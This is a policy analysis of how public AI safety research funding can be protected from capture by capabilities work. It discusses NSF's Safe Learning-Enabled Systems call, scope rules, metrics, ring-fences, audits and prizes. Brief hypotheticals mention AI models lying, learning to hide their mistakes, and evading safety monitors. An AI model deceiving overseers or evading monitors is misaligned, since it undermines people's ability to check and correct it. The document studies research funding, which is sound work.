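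The bill also orders a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST, either for another office in the Commerce Department or to become a separate agency within it. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it out of the department, to Energy, State or War. They worry about the same conflict that critics saw in the AEC. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, and if CAISI finds a serious risk in a profitable American model, it may have to slow the business its own department is trying to expand. The Energy Department has supercomputers and national security experience, but it also has agreements with AI companies, so a move there could bring back the same conflict.

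## Rules for calls, selection and measurement

A safety programme with a clear mandate can still fund capabilities research if its rules allow it. The wording of a call affects who applies, and the measures of success affect what grantees do with the money. In 2023 NSF included an explicit rule against funding capabilities research in its call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme it ran with two private donors.

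### What NSF would not fund

A learning-enabled system contains machine learning, such as a self-driving car or software that reads medical scans. Under *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on about 18 projects to make such systems safe in unpredictable conditions. NSF's partners were the foundation Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, a donor concerned about risks from advanced AI, which recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. Only American universities and non-profits could apply, for up to $800,000 over three years or up to $1.5 million over four.

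NSF said it would not fund projects that applied existing machine learning methods without considering safety, projects on learning systems that did not also focus on safety, or research on defending systems against adversaries. The exclusion that matters most for capture covered projects whose safety benefit came "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on standard performance measures "unrelated to safety". NSF gave accuracy on standard tasks as an example.

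A more accurate scan reader makes patients safer, so this rule excludes some work that improves safety. NSF did not give a reason, but it probably excluded this work because developers already have plenty of incentive to improve accuracy. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika had made a similar case for differential progress eight months earlier in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*.

Accuracy can also be a poor guide to safety. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, whereas a standard accuracy score counts all mistakes equally. Suppose one driving system makes ten mistakes in 10,000 trips, each a scraped bumper that costs $1,000. A more accurate system makes only five, but one of them injures a pedestrian at a cost of $500,000, so it does about 50 times as much harm overall.

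NSF's call left some room for work on performance. NSF said safety might require ways to inspect a model's internal logic and "methods for improving the performance by directly adapting the systems' internal logic". An applicant who wanted to use interpretability to build a better model could have cited that phrase.

### Required sections, reviewers and partners

Each proposal needed four labelled sections, and NSF returned any proposal that lacked one without reviewing it.

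- **Components** described the parts of the system that learn and explained why they suited it.
- **Rationale** set out in plain language what safety meant for the whole system, and why it was critical.
- **Safety Plan** listed the conditions under which the system should be safe, and a technique for finding out how safe it was.
- **Validation** explained how the team would test that technique. Teams asking for the larger grants had to include experiments on a real system.

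These sections required applicants to commit to a definition of safety before they received any money. A laboratory that relabelled its work on AI agents as "reliability" would have had to say when an agent counts as safe and how anyone could check, which takes more effort than changing a title. But applicants did not have to say how their work would affect capabilities.

NSF told reviewers to judge the same four sections, and its extra criteria repeat their descriptions almost word for word. Those criteria leave out the exclusion for performance work, so officials and reviewers had to remember it from earlier in the call to apply it. Reviewers also had to apply NSF's two criteria for all proposals: the potential to advance knowledge and the potential to benefit society. NSF counts greater economic competitiveness as a benefit to society, so a capabilities proposal could do well on both.

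NSF officials chose the outside reviewers, usually three to ten for each proposal, and NSF made the final decisions. The partners could observe the process and read the reviews without the reviewers' names. They would also receive information from the grantees' annual and final reports. The partners' employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

This gave the donors less power than the funders of Britain's Alignment Project, who could score applications by their own criteria. It stopped them from steering public money towards favoured projects, but also from blocking a proposal they thought was really capabilities research. Any influence they had probably came from agreeing the terms of the call beforehand, or from deciding afterwards whether to pay for another round.

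### Three invented proposals

One proposal that passes easily is for a monitor that stops a warehouse robot when it meets a situation unlike its training. The team promises that the robot will stop within half a second in 99 per cent of such cases, lists the floors and lighting it has allowed for, and plans to test the monitor on a real robot. The monitor will not make the robot better at moving boxes.

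Another team wants to train a scan reader on ten times as many images, which should raise its accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent and reduce missed tumours. The team can fill in all four sections, including a good plan for validation, but NSF should still reject the proposal because the whole safety benefit comes from higher accuracy. The team could object that accuracy in finding tumours is hardly "unrelated to safety". NSF's example of accuracy on standard tasks suggests that this objection should fail, but a sympathetic panel might accept it.

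The borderline proposal concerns a medical chatbot that answers 70 of 100 test questions correctly and 30 wrongly. The team will train it to reason through the evidence and to decline to answer when unsure. The table shows two possible results, assuming the chatbot declines only questions it would have answered wrongly.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Errors avoided by greater accuracy | Errors avoided by declining |
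|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the project | 70 | 30 | 0 | | |
| Mostly learns to decline | 75 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Mostly learns to reason | 86 | 10 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

The number of wrong answers falls from 30 to 10 either way. If the chatbot mostly learns to decline to answer, three-quarters of the safety gain has nothing to do with accuracy, and the project was within scope. If it mostly learns to reason, four-fifths of the gain is a by-product of better performance. Reviewers have to decide before either has happened, so they can apply the word "primarily" only by forecasting the result, and NSF gave them no threshold or test for it. A careful official might offer to fund only the work on declining.

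### What NSF funded

NSF announced 11 projects in the first round. Judging by its summaries, about five mainly detect, test or verify. For example, researchers at the University of Virginia are testing self-driving software in rare but realistic situations to find where it fails, and then fixing it. The others mostly build learning systems with safety limits or guarantees, for uses such as power grids and robots. No summary gives higher accuracy on a standard task as the project's aim. This is only weak evidence that the exclusion worked, because the summaries are one or two sentences long and the applicants knew the rule.

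A longer abstract, for Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, describes a project that clearly fits. The researchers are developing a formal language for stating what an autonomous system must do under uncertainty, and tools to check whether it does. They will test the tools on small self-driving cars. The tools give both a yes-or-no verdict and a numerical measure of safety, and could show that a car is unsafe without improving its driving.

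The safety work in a University of Pennsylvania project is harder to separate from work on performance. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes how Nikolai Matni and George Pappas planned to make a four-legged robot safer through a cycle of design and use. Matni said that a robot learns far more from slipping on a patch of oil than from walking on flat ground. He wants a theory that identifies such "safety rich data", so that developers know what to collect. The team will test its methods in search and rescue on rough terrain, where a robot that doesn't slip is both safer and better at its job. The exclusion does not cover this work, because walking on oil is not a standard task. But a theory of which data teach a robot most about safety might also help developers train models more efficiently for other purposes.

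The hardest award to classify went to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at the University of Illinois, who received $800,000 to make language models safer. Adams (2024) reports in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* that they count false and inconsistent answers as unsafe, along with harmful ones. They plan to develop metrics that a computer can calculate from a model's answers without human labels, and then to retrain open models to give fewer unsafe answers. They also want models to recognise unfamiliar situations and match their responses to users' objectives.

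Detecting false answers and recognising unfamiliar questions are reasonable safety aims. Matching responses to users' objectives is close to ordinary helpfulness, and truthfulness scores rose strongly with general capability in the 2024 study of safetywashing. Whether the project falls under the exclusion depends on where its gains come from. If the same model becomes more truthful while its scores in mathematics and general knowledge do not change, the researchers have made differential progress. Consistency is also a flawed measure, because a model that always gives the same false answer is perfectly consistent.

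The known awards mostly comply with the exclusion, apart from some borderline overlap. But NSF keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule led reviewers to reject any proposals or discouraged people from applying.

### What happened after the awards

In February 2025 Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania organised a workshop for the grantees and other researchers. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives some idea of the programme's progress. Most of the grantees came from control theory, formal methods or the study of computer-controlled machines. Researchers in these fields can often define safety precisely, for example as a drone never hitting the ceiling, which may be why so many awards fit the call well.

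The workshop report proposes a much wider agenda than NSF's original call. The organisers had invited specialists in language models because they considered better factuality and logical reasoning critical to safety. One of the four working groups discussed attacks and defences, which NSF had excluded from the call. The participants also argued that governments should fund AI safety because it is hard to profit from. That is a good argument for funding verification tools, but not for funding factuality and reasoning, which AI companies already sell. A later call based on this agenda would need the performance exclusion even more than the original.

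The report is not an independent evaluation. The participants included grantees and NSF staff, among them two of the four officials named as contacts in the call, and they discussed future research rather than measuring what the grants had achieved. NSF's page for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* now lists the programme as archived, but some of the research continues, such as Augusta University's part of its project, which runs until the end of November 2026.

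### Weak points in the rules

NSF relied heavily on what researchers wrote about their own work. An NSF award abstract on CPS-VO, a website for researchers, promises systems that are "robust to extreme events" and methods for "monitoring them for anomalous and unsafe behavior". Both phrases also appear in the call. Whether or not this programme funded the project, the abstract shows how easily an applicant can use a funder's language. The work may be good, but the wording is not evidence of that. Grantees also write the final public summary of their results, which NSF posts without changes.

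Because this call excluded work on adversaries, it could not fund research on resisting attacks. In the 2024 measurements, more capable chat models tended to be worse at resisting several kinds of attack, so research on resisting those attacks is among the safety work that is hardest to confuse with capabilities research. NSF may have excluded it to avoid duplicating its cybersecurity programme, which *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) lists alongside this one.

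Schmidt Sciences, a private donor, ruled out formal verification "for now" in its *SAFE AI Research Agenda* (2024), while NSF had named verification among the methods it would support. Exclusions like these limit which methods get funded but do nothing to keep out capabilities research. A funder that wants to prevent capture has to write a separate rule against it and decide how to enforce that rule.

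### Measuring the gain beyond capability

Calls could also require applicants to report the capabilities correlation of their main safety measure, which is how closely models' scores on that measure follow their general capability. This would flag a proposal to measure success with Brier scores, for example, because Brier scores rank models almost exactly as accuracy does.

Applicants could lower the correlation by including models with extra safety training, or by choosing a test so noisy that its scores correlate with nothing. A strict limit would also reject good work on truthfulness, even if that work could make a model more truthful without making it more capable. It would be better to treat a high correlation as a reason to ask for more evidence. Researchers have calculated these correlations for many benchmarks, but NSF did not ask for them in its call, and the Alignment Project's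 five published criteria do not mention them.

The further evidence could be a comparison of safety at equal capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring how much a method improves both safety and general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. When they plotted ImageNet accuracy against anomaly detection, some methods detected anomalies better than the general trend predicted.

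The gain beyond the trend is:

Extra safety gain = (S₁ − S₀) − b(C₁ − C₀)

*S* is the safety score and *C* is the capability score, each measured before (0) and after (1) the project. The number *b* is how much the safety score usually rises with each point of capability. Suppose a team raises its detection score from 60 to 68 while accuracy rises from 70 to 75, and *b* is 0.8. The 5-point rise in accuracy explains 4 points of the improvement, so the extra gain is the other 4.

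Hendrycks and Mazeika also discuss improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but a funder should not calculate one literally. A project with a safety gain of 2 points and a capability gain of 0.1 has a ratio of 20, while one with the same safety gain and a capability gain of 0.01 has a ratio of 200, although the two projects are practically the same.

The difference is also flawed because it rises when a method reduces capabilities. A method that adds 1 point of safety and removes 10 points of accuracy would have an extra gain of 11. Funders therefore need to see the changes in both scores as well as the difference. A team could also cheat by comparing its method with a badly tuned version of the original model, or by leaving out the capability tests on which its method helps most.

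Some valuable work would score zero, because a method that improved both accuracy and robustness along the usual trend would show no extra gain. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that training a model on a large general dataset before its main task can improve both. Some researchers have voluntarily compared their results with the trend, but the habit has not always lasted, so a funder would do better to make the comparison a condition of the grant.

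### Asking applicants about capabilities

Some projects have no score to compare, particularly at the proposal stage. For these, a funder could use the six questions about the balance between safety and capabilities from the questionnaire in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote the questionnaire for researchers analysing their own papers. The table applies the six questions to the invented medical chatbot.

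| Question, in short | Possible answer for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | The model learns to decline when it is unsure |
| How could it speed up capabilities or bring severe risks closer? | Better reasoning about medicine may carry over to other subjects |
| Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually study? | Yes, answering questions |
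| Does it advance general goals such as prediction, reasoning or planning? | Yes, reasoning |
| In people, does the skill go with general cognitive ability or education? | Yes for medical knowledge, less clearly for admitting ignorance |
| Does safety improve along with, or because of, other capabilities? | Partly |

The answers show reviewers which half of the project belongs in a safety programme. NSF could have asked for them in a fifth required section and returned proposals that left it out, as it did with proposals missing any of the other four.

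Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the questionnaire for five papers, including some of their own. One of these, which introduced text-based games for testing whether AI agents behave morally, shows both the value and the limits of the questionnaire. To speed up their experiments, the researchers had modified a widely used software library so that it generated text from a language model more efficiently. They disclosed that this contributed to capabilities research, but they did not tick the box for general goals, which lists efficiency, because other tools already offered similar speedups. They may well be right, but they were judging their own work, and an applicant competing for $800,000 would have a stronger reason to be lenient.

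Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against treating every "yes" as a fault, and a funder that did so could exclude too much. Their list of general goals is broad enough to cover much alignment work. Another question is whether an approach greatly reduces capabilities or economic value, since developers under competitive pressure may not use one that does. They answered "yes" for adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool but less accurate and more expensive to train, and they noted that most real image classifiers don't use it. A funder that rejected methods that harm capabilities as well as those that help them would have little left to fund.

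Hendrycks and Mazeika also considered the objection that some long-term safety problems can't be studied without first advancing capabilities. They answered that many neglected safety problems can already be studied, and that safety researchers can leave general advances to others and use them later. This is a good default for a public funder with little money, but it would probably have ruled out early work on learning from human feedback, which Christiano considered necessary for studying harder problems.

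### Safety specialists on panels

The usefulness of an applicant's answers depends on who reviews them. A safety specialist is more likely to notice that a "reliability" project is ordinary work on AI agents, or that a team has compared its monitor with an outdated one. NSF required reviewers to be experts in the proposals' fields, but a robotics expert could meet that requirement for a proposal on self-driving cars. The Alignment Project came closer to using safety specialists, since AI Security Institute staff judged the initial proposals. It has not published a comparison between their choices and those other reviewers would have made.

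Specialists sometimes miss relabelled capabilities research and sometimes reject genuine safety projects. Suppose that 20 of 100 applications are relabelled capabilities research, and specialists catch 16 of them but also reject eight of the 80 genuine safety projects. The relabelled share falls from 20 per cent of all applications to about 5 per cent of those remaining. If the agency can fund only 20 projects, the eight wrongful rejections do little harm, because 72 genuine projects remain. Such mistakes do much more harm in a field with few good applicants.

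In the medical-school experiment described earlier, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, so safety specialists might be hardest on safety proposals. An agency could reduce this effect by asking the specialists only whether a project is within scope and leaving the scoring to a mixed panel. It would still have to watch for conflicts of interest, because in a small field the specialists may be judging friends or rivals, and some may work for AI companies. They may also distrust unfamiliar approaches. Most of NSF's grantees came from fields such as control theory, and a panel of language-model specialists might have rejected some of them.

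### Milestones that a larger model cannot meet

A team whose project was within scope when it won its grant can still drift out of scope, or claim credit for other people's progress. Suppose a team promises that within two years its deception monitor will catch 80 per cent of planted lies. At the start the monitor catches 65 per cent, while an ordinary model told to look for lies catches 50. Two years later the monitor runs on a newer model and catches 80 per cent, meeting the milestone. But the newer model catches 78 per cent without the team's method, so the method's contribution has fallen from 15 percentage points to 2.

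A better milestone would require the monitor to beat the best available ordinary model by 10 points on the day of the test. The funder, or someone it trusts, should choose and run that model, because the team would gain from giving it poor instructions. The team also should not be able to choose the lies after seeing which ones its monitor catches.

Even a fair version of this rule could penalise good research. A team may have made a real advance that a company then overtook, or it may have discovered why models deceive without building anything that can be scored. A missed milestone should therefore lead to a review rather than automatically end the grant. The rule makes little sense for some projects, such as a mathematical proof or a new test for dangerous behaviour.

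ARIA tried part of this idea in its £18 million call for Safeguarded AI. Applicants had to allow for general progress in AI when they predicted their own results. ARIA cancelled the award, so no team had to meet its prediction.

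## Protecting the budget, the staff and the independence of a programme

A well-written call for proposals cannot help a programme that later loses its budget, its experts or its freedom to choose projects. Most protections against these losses limit what ministers, agencies and companies can do, so they also remove flexibility that a good official might use well.

### The genome project's share for ethics

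The Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, has the longest record of ring-fencing money to study a technology's risks. James Watson, its first director at NIH, announced in October 1988 that part of the budget would pay for research on the project's ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). One worry was that insurers and employers would discriminate against people with genetic disorders.

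*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) describes how the Human Genome Project's two main American sponsors funded this research, known as ELSI. NIH's genome centre gave ELSI grants 3 per cent of its budget at first and 5 per cent from 1991. The Department of Energy gave 3 per cent after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing. In 1993 Congress wrote the NIH share into law at "not less than 5 percent".

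The NIH programme received $1.57 million in fiscal 1990 and about $22 million in 2020. In fiscal 2023 it received $23.53 million, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

The money created a research field where almost no literature had existed. By September 1991 the genome centre had funded 25 grants and ten conferences, and in 2020 the programme spent about $4 million on training alone. Dolan and colleagues say ELSI research contributed to the 2008 American law against genetic discrimination and to the evidence in the Supreme Court case that Myriad Genetics lost over patents on human genes. They work in the field, and the programme funds a centre listed among their affiliations, so they have some reason to stress its successes.

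### Secure money, little influence

Hanna (1995), a science policy consultant, doubted that this was the best way to deal with the social consequences of genetics. The working group that guided the programme had no power to make policy, and the genome centre's director could dismiss most of its members at any time. Its early priorities were privacy, genetic testing and fairness. It neglected commercial influence on research and conflicts of interest among genome scientists, the kinds of problem that matter most for capture.

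Some observers thought Watson saw the ethics budget as a political necessity that let him get on with the science. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who later chaired the working group, reported that he said he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". But people who had worked closely with Watson told Hanna that he sincerely believed in the ethics research.

The group's independence did not last. In 1996 Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed its plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Andrews resigned, accusing the centre of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied silencing the group but said its autonomy had limits because it was not a free-standing commission. After an outside review the remaining members resigned, and by 1997 the group was gone. Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins meant to curb the group,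 and note that other committees took over much of its policy work. The 5 per cent share survived the dispute because the law protected the amount of money, though not the people who advised on its use.

The minimum also became close to a maximum. Watson had suggested in 1991 that the share could reach 10 per cent by 1996, but from 2018 to 2021 it stayed between 5.1 and 5.4 per cent. In 2021 the programme received about $23 million, roughly $1 million more than the minimum. Officials can treat a legal minimum as the correct amount, and anyone who asks for more has to explain why Congress got it wrong. But the share might have fallen without the law. The 1993 act did not cover the Department of Energy's smaller programme, and the department eventually closed it, possibly for other reasons.

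A ring-fence would be harder to enforce in AI, where safety and capabilities research are not as easy to tell apart as an ethics study and DNA sequencing. Suppose an agency spends $100 million a year on AI, $8 million of it on safety, and a new law requires it to spend a third on safety. The agency can comply by cancelling about $25 million of other projects to fund safety work, or by reclassifying $25 million of its existing work on "reliable" systems as safety research. Unless somebody outside the agency checks the classification, the ring-fence makes relabelling more attractive.

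### Where the call for a third stands

The best-known proposal for a ring-fence in AI is much larger than the genome project's. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It described a third as comparable to spending on capabilities. If all the remaining money went to capabilities, they would get twice as much as safety, so the two are comparable only if a good part of it goes to something else, such as applications.

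Their broad list of qualifying research includes honesty, robustness, interpretability, reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities and defending against misuse. They acknowledge that some aspects of robustness improve as models grow, so a company could count some ordinary capabilities work towards the third it is meant to spend on safety.

No government or leading AI company appears to have adopted the one-third share. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reports two company figures, both for computing power rather than money. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, commits them to monitoring and outside audits but reserves no computing power for safety research. A month earlier, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed a legal minimum for companies.

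| Source of the share | Size | Share of what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH genome programme | At least 5% | The genome institute's outside research grants | Law since 1993 |
| Bengio and colleagues | At least one-third | AI research and development budgets | Proposed |
| OpenAI | 20% | Computing power it had secured by July 2023, over four years | Pledged |
| Anthropic | About 6% | Computing power used for research | Company's estimate, 2026 |
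| AI Futures Project | 5%, rising to perhaps 25% | All of a company's computing power | Proposed |

The shares measure different things, so the table cannot show how far any company is from a third. Anthropic's estimate is also rough because it relies on best-effort labels for a single week. The company plans its computing power as one pool and doesn't assess each workload separately, so an auditor would have few records to check.

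Gan also modelled what a regulator loses by fixing a company's safety share before knowing how productive safety research will be. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent. Fixing the share early does little harm if the research only turns out to be more or less productive than expected. If safety work also advances capabilities, the fixed share leaves the risk about 5 percentage points higher than the best share chosen with full knowledge would. The risks in the model are assumptions, so the exact figure means little, but the result suggests that anyone setting a ring-fence should first try to find out how much the safety work advances capabilities.

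### Legal mandates

Besides ring-fencing money, a legislature can protect an organisation's purpose by giving it a statutory mandate. The House bill described earlier would give CAISI one, and Transformer suggested the added stability might help the centre attract staff.

A mandate set in law is slow to change. One written in 2022 to test chatbots might have left out AI agents that act on their own, and the centre would have had to wait for Congress before spending money on testing them. A broader mandate avoids this problem but gives officials more room to drift away from safety work.

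A mandate can also fail because the organisation is too small to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this criticism of a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. If companies released ten models in a year and CAISI had the staff to evaluate only six on time, the other four could legally be released before their evaluations were finished.

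### Separation from agencies that promote AI

Moving a safety body out of an agency that promotes AI removes one source of pressure on that body. The nuclear split of 1974 was meant to do the same. A draft bill called the Great American AI Act would do this only partly. According to Transformer, it would take CAISI out of NIST but leave it in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth. CAISI would also license outside auditors of AI companies. The companies would need an auditor but would not have to follow its advice.

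A safety body that becomes independent can lose its access to frontier models. CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements, and a company may share less with an organisation it sees as a future regulator. Bengio and colleagues would solve this by requiring developers to give outside auditors access to a model's inner workings and permission to retrain it. Without such a law, a separate agency may be unable to examine models properly, even if it is free to criticise them.

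The ELSI programme had a similar problem. In 1992 a House committee proposed a separate advisory commission, paid for with part of the ELSI grant money. Supporters of the existing programme valued having researchers close to the science, where they could see problems early. Dolan and colleagues conclude that bodies outside NIH should make national policy, while the ELSI programme supplies research and helps others use it. An AI safety programme could divide the work the same way. Its researchers would have close access to companies, and a separate body would decide what to do about their findings.

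### Outside audits of the whole portfolio

Audits can expose relabelling and drift that nobody would notice when reviewing one grant at a time. But the nanotechnology audits described earlier found many mislabelled projects and changed little. An audit therefore needs a consequence, such as a rule that a mislabelled project no longer counts towards a ring-fence.

The cost would be modest. If two reviewers each spent two days on each of the Alignment Project's 60 grants, at an assumed rate of £800 a day, the reviews would cost £192,000, or 0.7 per cent of the fund. Reviewers would probably need longer if they compared each team's work before and after the grant, which is the best way to catch an application that misstates its purpose.

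An audit of companies would be much harder, because outsiders can't see most of the research. A commenter in the forum discussion *how much of ai labs research is safety* argued that only non-public data could answer that question. Companies rarely publish work that improves their best models, but many publish safety research, so a count of their papers would overstate the safety share. A public funder can avoid this problem with its own grantees by requiring them to report everything they did with the money.

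### Limits on industry co-funding

A cap on company contributions would reduce the influence of firms that want commercially useful projects, but it would also leave less money for research. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million. If the rules had limited each company to 10 per cent of the total, OpenAI could have given only about £2.4 million, and the fund would have lost £3.2 million, enough for about seven average projects.

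A cap is also easy to get around, since a company can give computing credits, staff time or access to models instead of cash. For Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF instead took money from private donors but kept them out of choosing projects. This costs less than a cap and deals with the influence more directly, but it does not remove the subtler pressure on officials who hope the donor will pay for another round.

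### Who may own, publish or use the results

Rules on patents and publication can either restrict the sharing of research or require it. ARIA wanted its cancelled award to go to an organisation that would prevent leaks of models and algorithms, which limits spillover. AI Futures Project would instead make companies publish the code and results from the minimum computing they must devote to safety. If a company used that computing for capabilities research, it would pay the whole cost while its competitors shared the benefit. Auditors could then check that the work was public without having to decide whether each experiment was about safety.

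Compulsory publication removes the commercial motive for capture but makes it easier for safety research to advance capabilities. AI Futures Project's own example gives 70 per cent of computing power to customers, 25 per cent to published safety research and 5 per cent to capabilities research. It assumes that the safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of computing power would, which would double the effective amount of capabilities research.

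AI Futures Project also expects companies to keep their best code and algorithms out of experiments they have to publish, which could make the safety research less relevant to real products. It would allow some exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design. It would start at 5 per cent, which is low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

Secrecy can also harm safety. Suppose a team finds that a certain training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. If the funder keeps the finding secret because the team's tools would also help train better models, other developers will go on using the method. A better rule would let the team publish the finding and withhold the tools, but many findings can't be separated from the tools that produced them.

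Ownership rules can also protect access. In the research consortium that Kraprayoon proposes, companies would keep full commercial rights and the government could use the results for its own purposes. Alternatively, a patent pool would give companies access to many patented inventions through one agreement. A pool would stop a single company from preventing others from using a safety method, but it would not stop anyone from using the method to improve capabilities.

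### Matching rules against displacement

A matching rule makes a company spend its own money alongside a grant. In the earlier example, a company had planned to spend £4 million on safety before it won a £10 million grant. If the funder requires £2 million in matching money, the company can still cut its own spending by half, and safety research grows by £8 million. If the funder requires £5 million, the company has to add £1 million to its plan, and safety research grows by £11 million. To prevent a cut, the match has to be at least as large as the company's planned spending, which only the company knows.

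The funder could instead require the company to maintain last year's safety spending, but the company might relabel other work to reach that figure, and Anthropic's one-week estimate shows how little data there may be for setting a baseline. Matching also favours rich applicants. A university without spare money might have to find a company partner, which would bring in the commercial influence that limits on co-funding are meant to keep out. ARIA's cancelled award also required money from other funders, but such a rule shares costs and does not by itself prevent displacement.

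### Pay and fixed terms

Higher pay slows the loss of experts to companies, but a fixed budget then pays for fewer of them. Some experts will work for the government even at lower pay. Transformer reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop learning from human feedback, is head of AI safety at CAISI.

Short appointments can attract people who would not give up a company career for good, as Kratsios hoped when he proposed "tours of duty". Kraprayoon suggests that researchers could serve fixed terms managing small, fast grants, and that the best could then take permanent posts. The fellowship scheme, including the grants, would cost about $40 million a year, four times what Congress gives CAISI. However, a manager who expects to return to industry in two years may hesitate to reject a proposal from a likely employer. The agency can keep managers away from such proposals, but in a small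 field that may leave them with little to do.

A fixed term can also protect the head of a programme. If a law had set a term for CAISI's director and allowed dismissal only for misconduct, the White House would have found it harder to remove Collin Burns after four days. The same law would also make it harder to remove a director who let the programme drift from its purpose.

### Public computing power

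Researchers who run experiments on a company's computers may design their projects around its products or avoid results that would embarrass it. Public computing schemes make them less dependent on companies. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource pilot, led by NSF, has given researchers computing time since 2024, with safe and trustworthy AI as an early focus. Britain has its own AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI and Dawn supercomputers. Such machines are expensive and soon out of date. As a cheaper source, AI Futures Project suggests letting companies meet part of their safety minimum by donating computing power to outside non-profits.

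Computing power doesn't provide access to frontier models, so a university might still be limited to studying open ones. Researchers can also use the same computing power to train more capable models. A funder could approve computing time for each experiment separately and record what ran, although this would slow exploratory work.

### Prizes for verified results

A prize pays for a result, however the winner described the project. Bengio et al. and Kraprayoon both propose prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that meets a stated standard if somebody develops it. Kraprayoon recommends these commitments only for problems with clear technical milestones, such as securing the large computer clusters used to train AI.

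Prizes shift the risk of failure to the researchers. Suppose a £2 million prize goes to the first team whose monitor catches 90 per cent of deceptive answers. A team with a 20 per cent chance of winning would receive £400,000 on average, so spending £300,000 on an attempt looks worthwhile. But the team also has an 80 per cent chance of losing the £300,000. A company can absorb that loss but a small university group probably can't, so the prize could attract more company entries than a grant would.

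Verification is the other weakness. As with the grant milestones described earlier, the monitor should also have to beat the best ordinary model, or the prize may reward capabilities progress. A monitor may pass the test and then fail once models learn to evade it, so the funder could hold back half the prize for a year while other researchers try to break the winning system. This would make the result more reliable, but small teams would find it even harder to take part.

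### Matching protections to mechanisms

Nobody has tested any of these protections in public AI safety funding by comparing programmes with and without it. In the table, "tested in another field" means that there is a record of the results elsewhere, even if they were mixed. "In use, untested" means that public funders of AI research already use the measure, but there is no evidence yet of how well it prevents capture.

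| Mechanism | Protection | How the protection can fail | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency moves safety money to more exciting work | Ring-fence | The minimum becomes the maximum, or relabelled work fills the share | Tested in another field (genome research) |
| A government rewrites a programme's purpose | Statutory mandate | The organisation lacks the staff or power to carry it out | Only proposed for CAISI |
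| An agency that promotes the technology puts pressure on safety work | Separate agency | It loses access to models, or nobody acts on its findings | Tested in another field (nuclear power), with unclear results |
| Applicants or agencies relabel existing work | Outside audit | Nobody has to act on the results | Tested in another field (nanotechnology), with little effect |
| Capabilities proposals enter through a broad call | Scope exclusion | Reviewers interpret it loosely | In use, untested (NSF) |
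| Companies influence the choice of projects | Keeping donors out of selection | Officials still want to please donors | In use, untested (NSF) |
| Companies influence the choice of projects | Cap on company money | Companies give credits or staff instead | Only proposed |
| Safety results improve capabilities | Limits on release | Useful safety findings stay secret | Only proposed (ARIA never made its award) |
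| Researchers choose work that a company can profit from | Compulsory publication | Spillover increases, and the safety work becomes less relevant | Only proposed |
| A grant replaces a company's own safety spending | Matching rule with a baseline | The company understates its plans or relabels other work | Only proposed |
| Companies hire away experts | Higher pay and fixed terms | The budget buys fewer people, who may favour future employers | Only proposed |
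| Researchers depend on companies' computers | Public computing power | Researchers lack frontier models or train more capable ones | In use, untested (United States and Britain) |
| Performance is easier to show than safety | Prizes for verified safety results | Small teams can't afford to lose, or a larger model wins | Only proposed |
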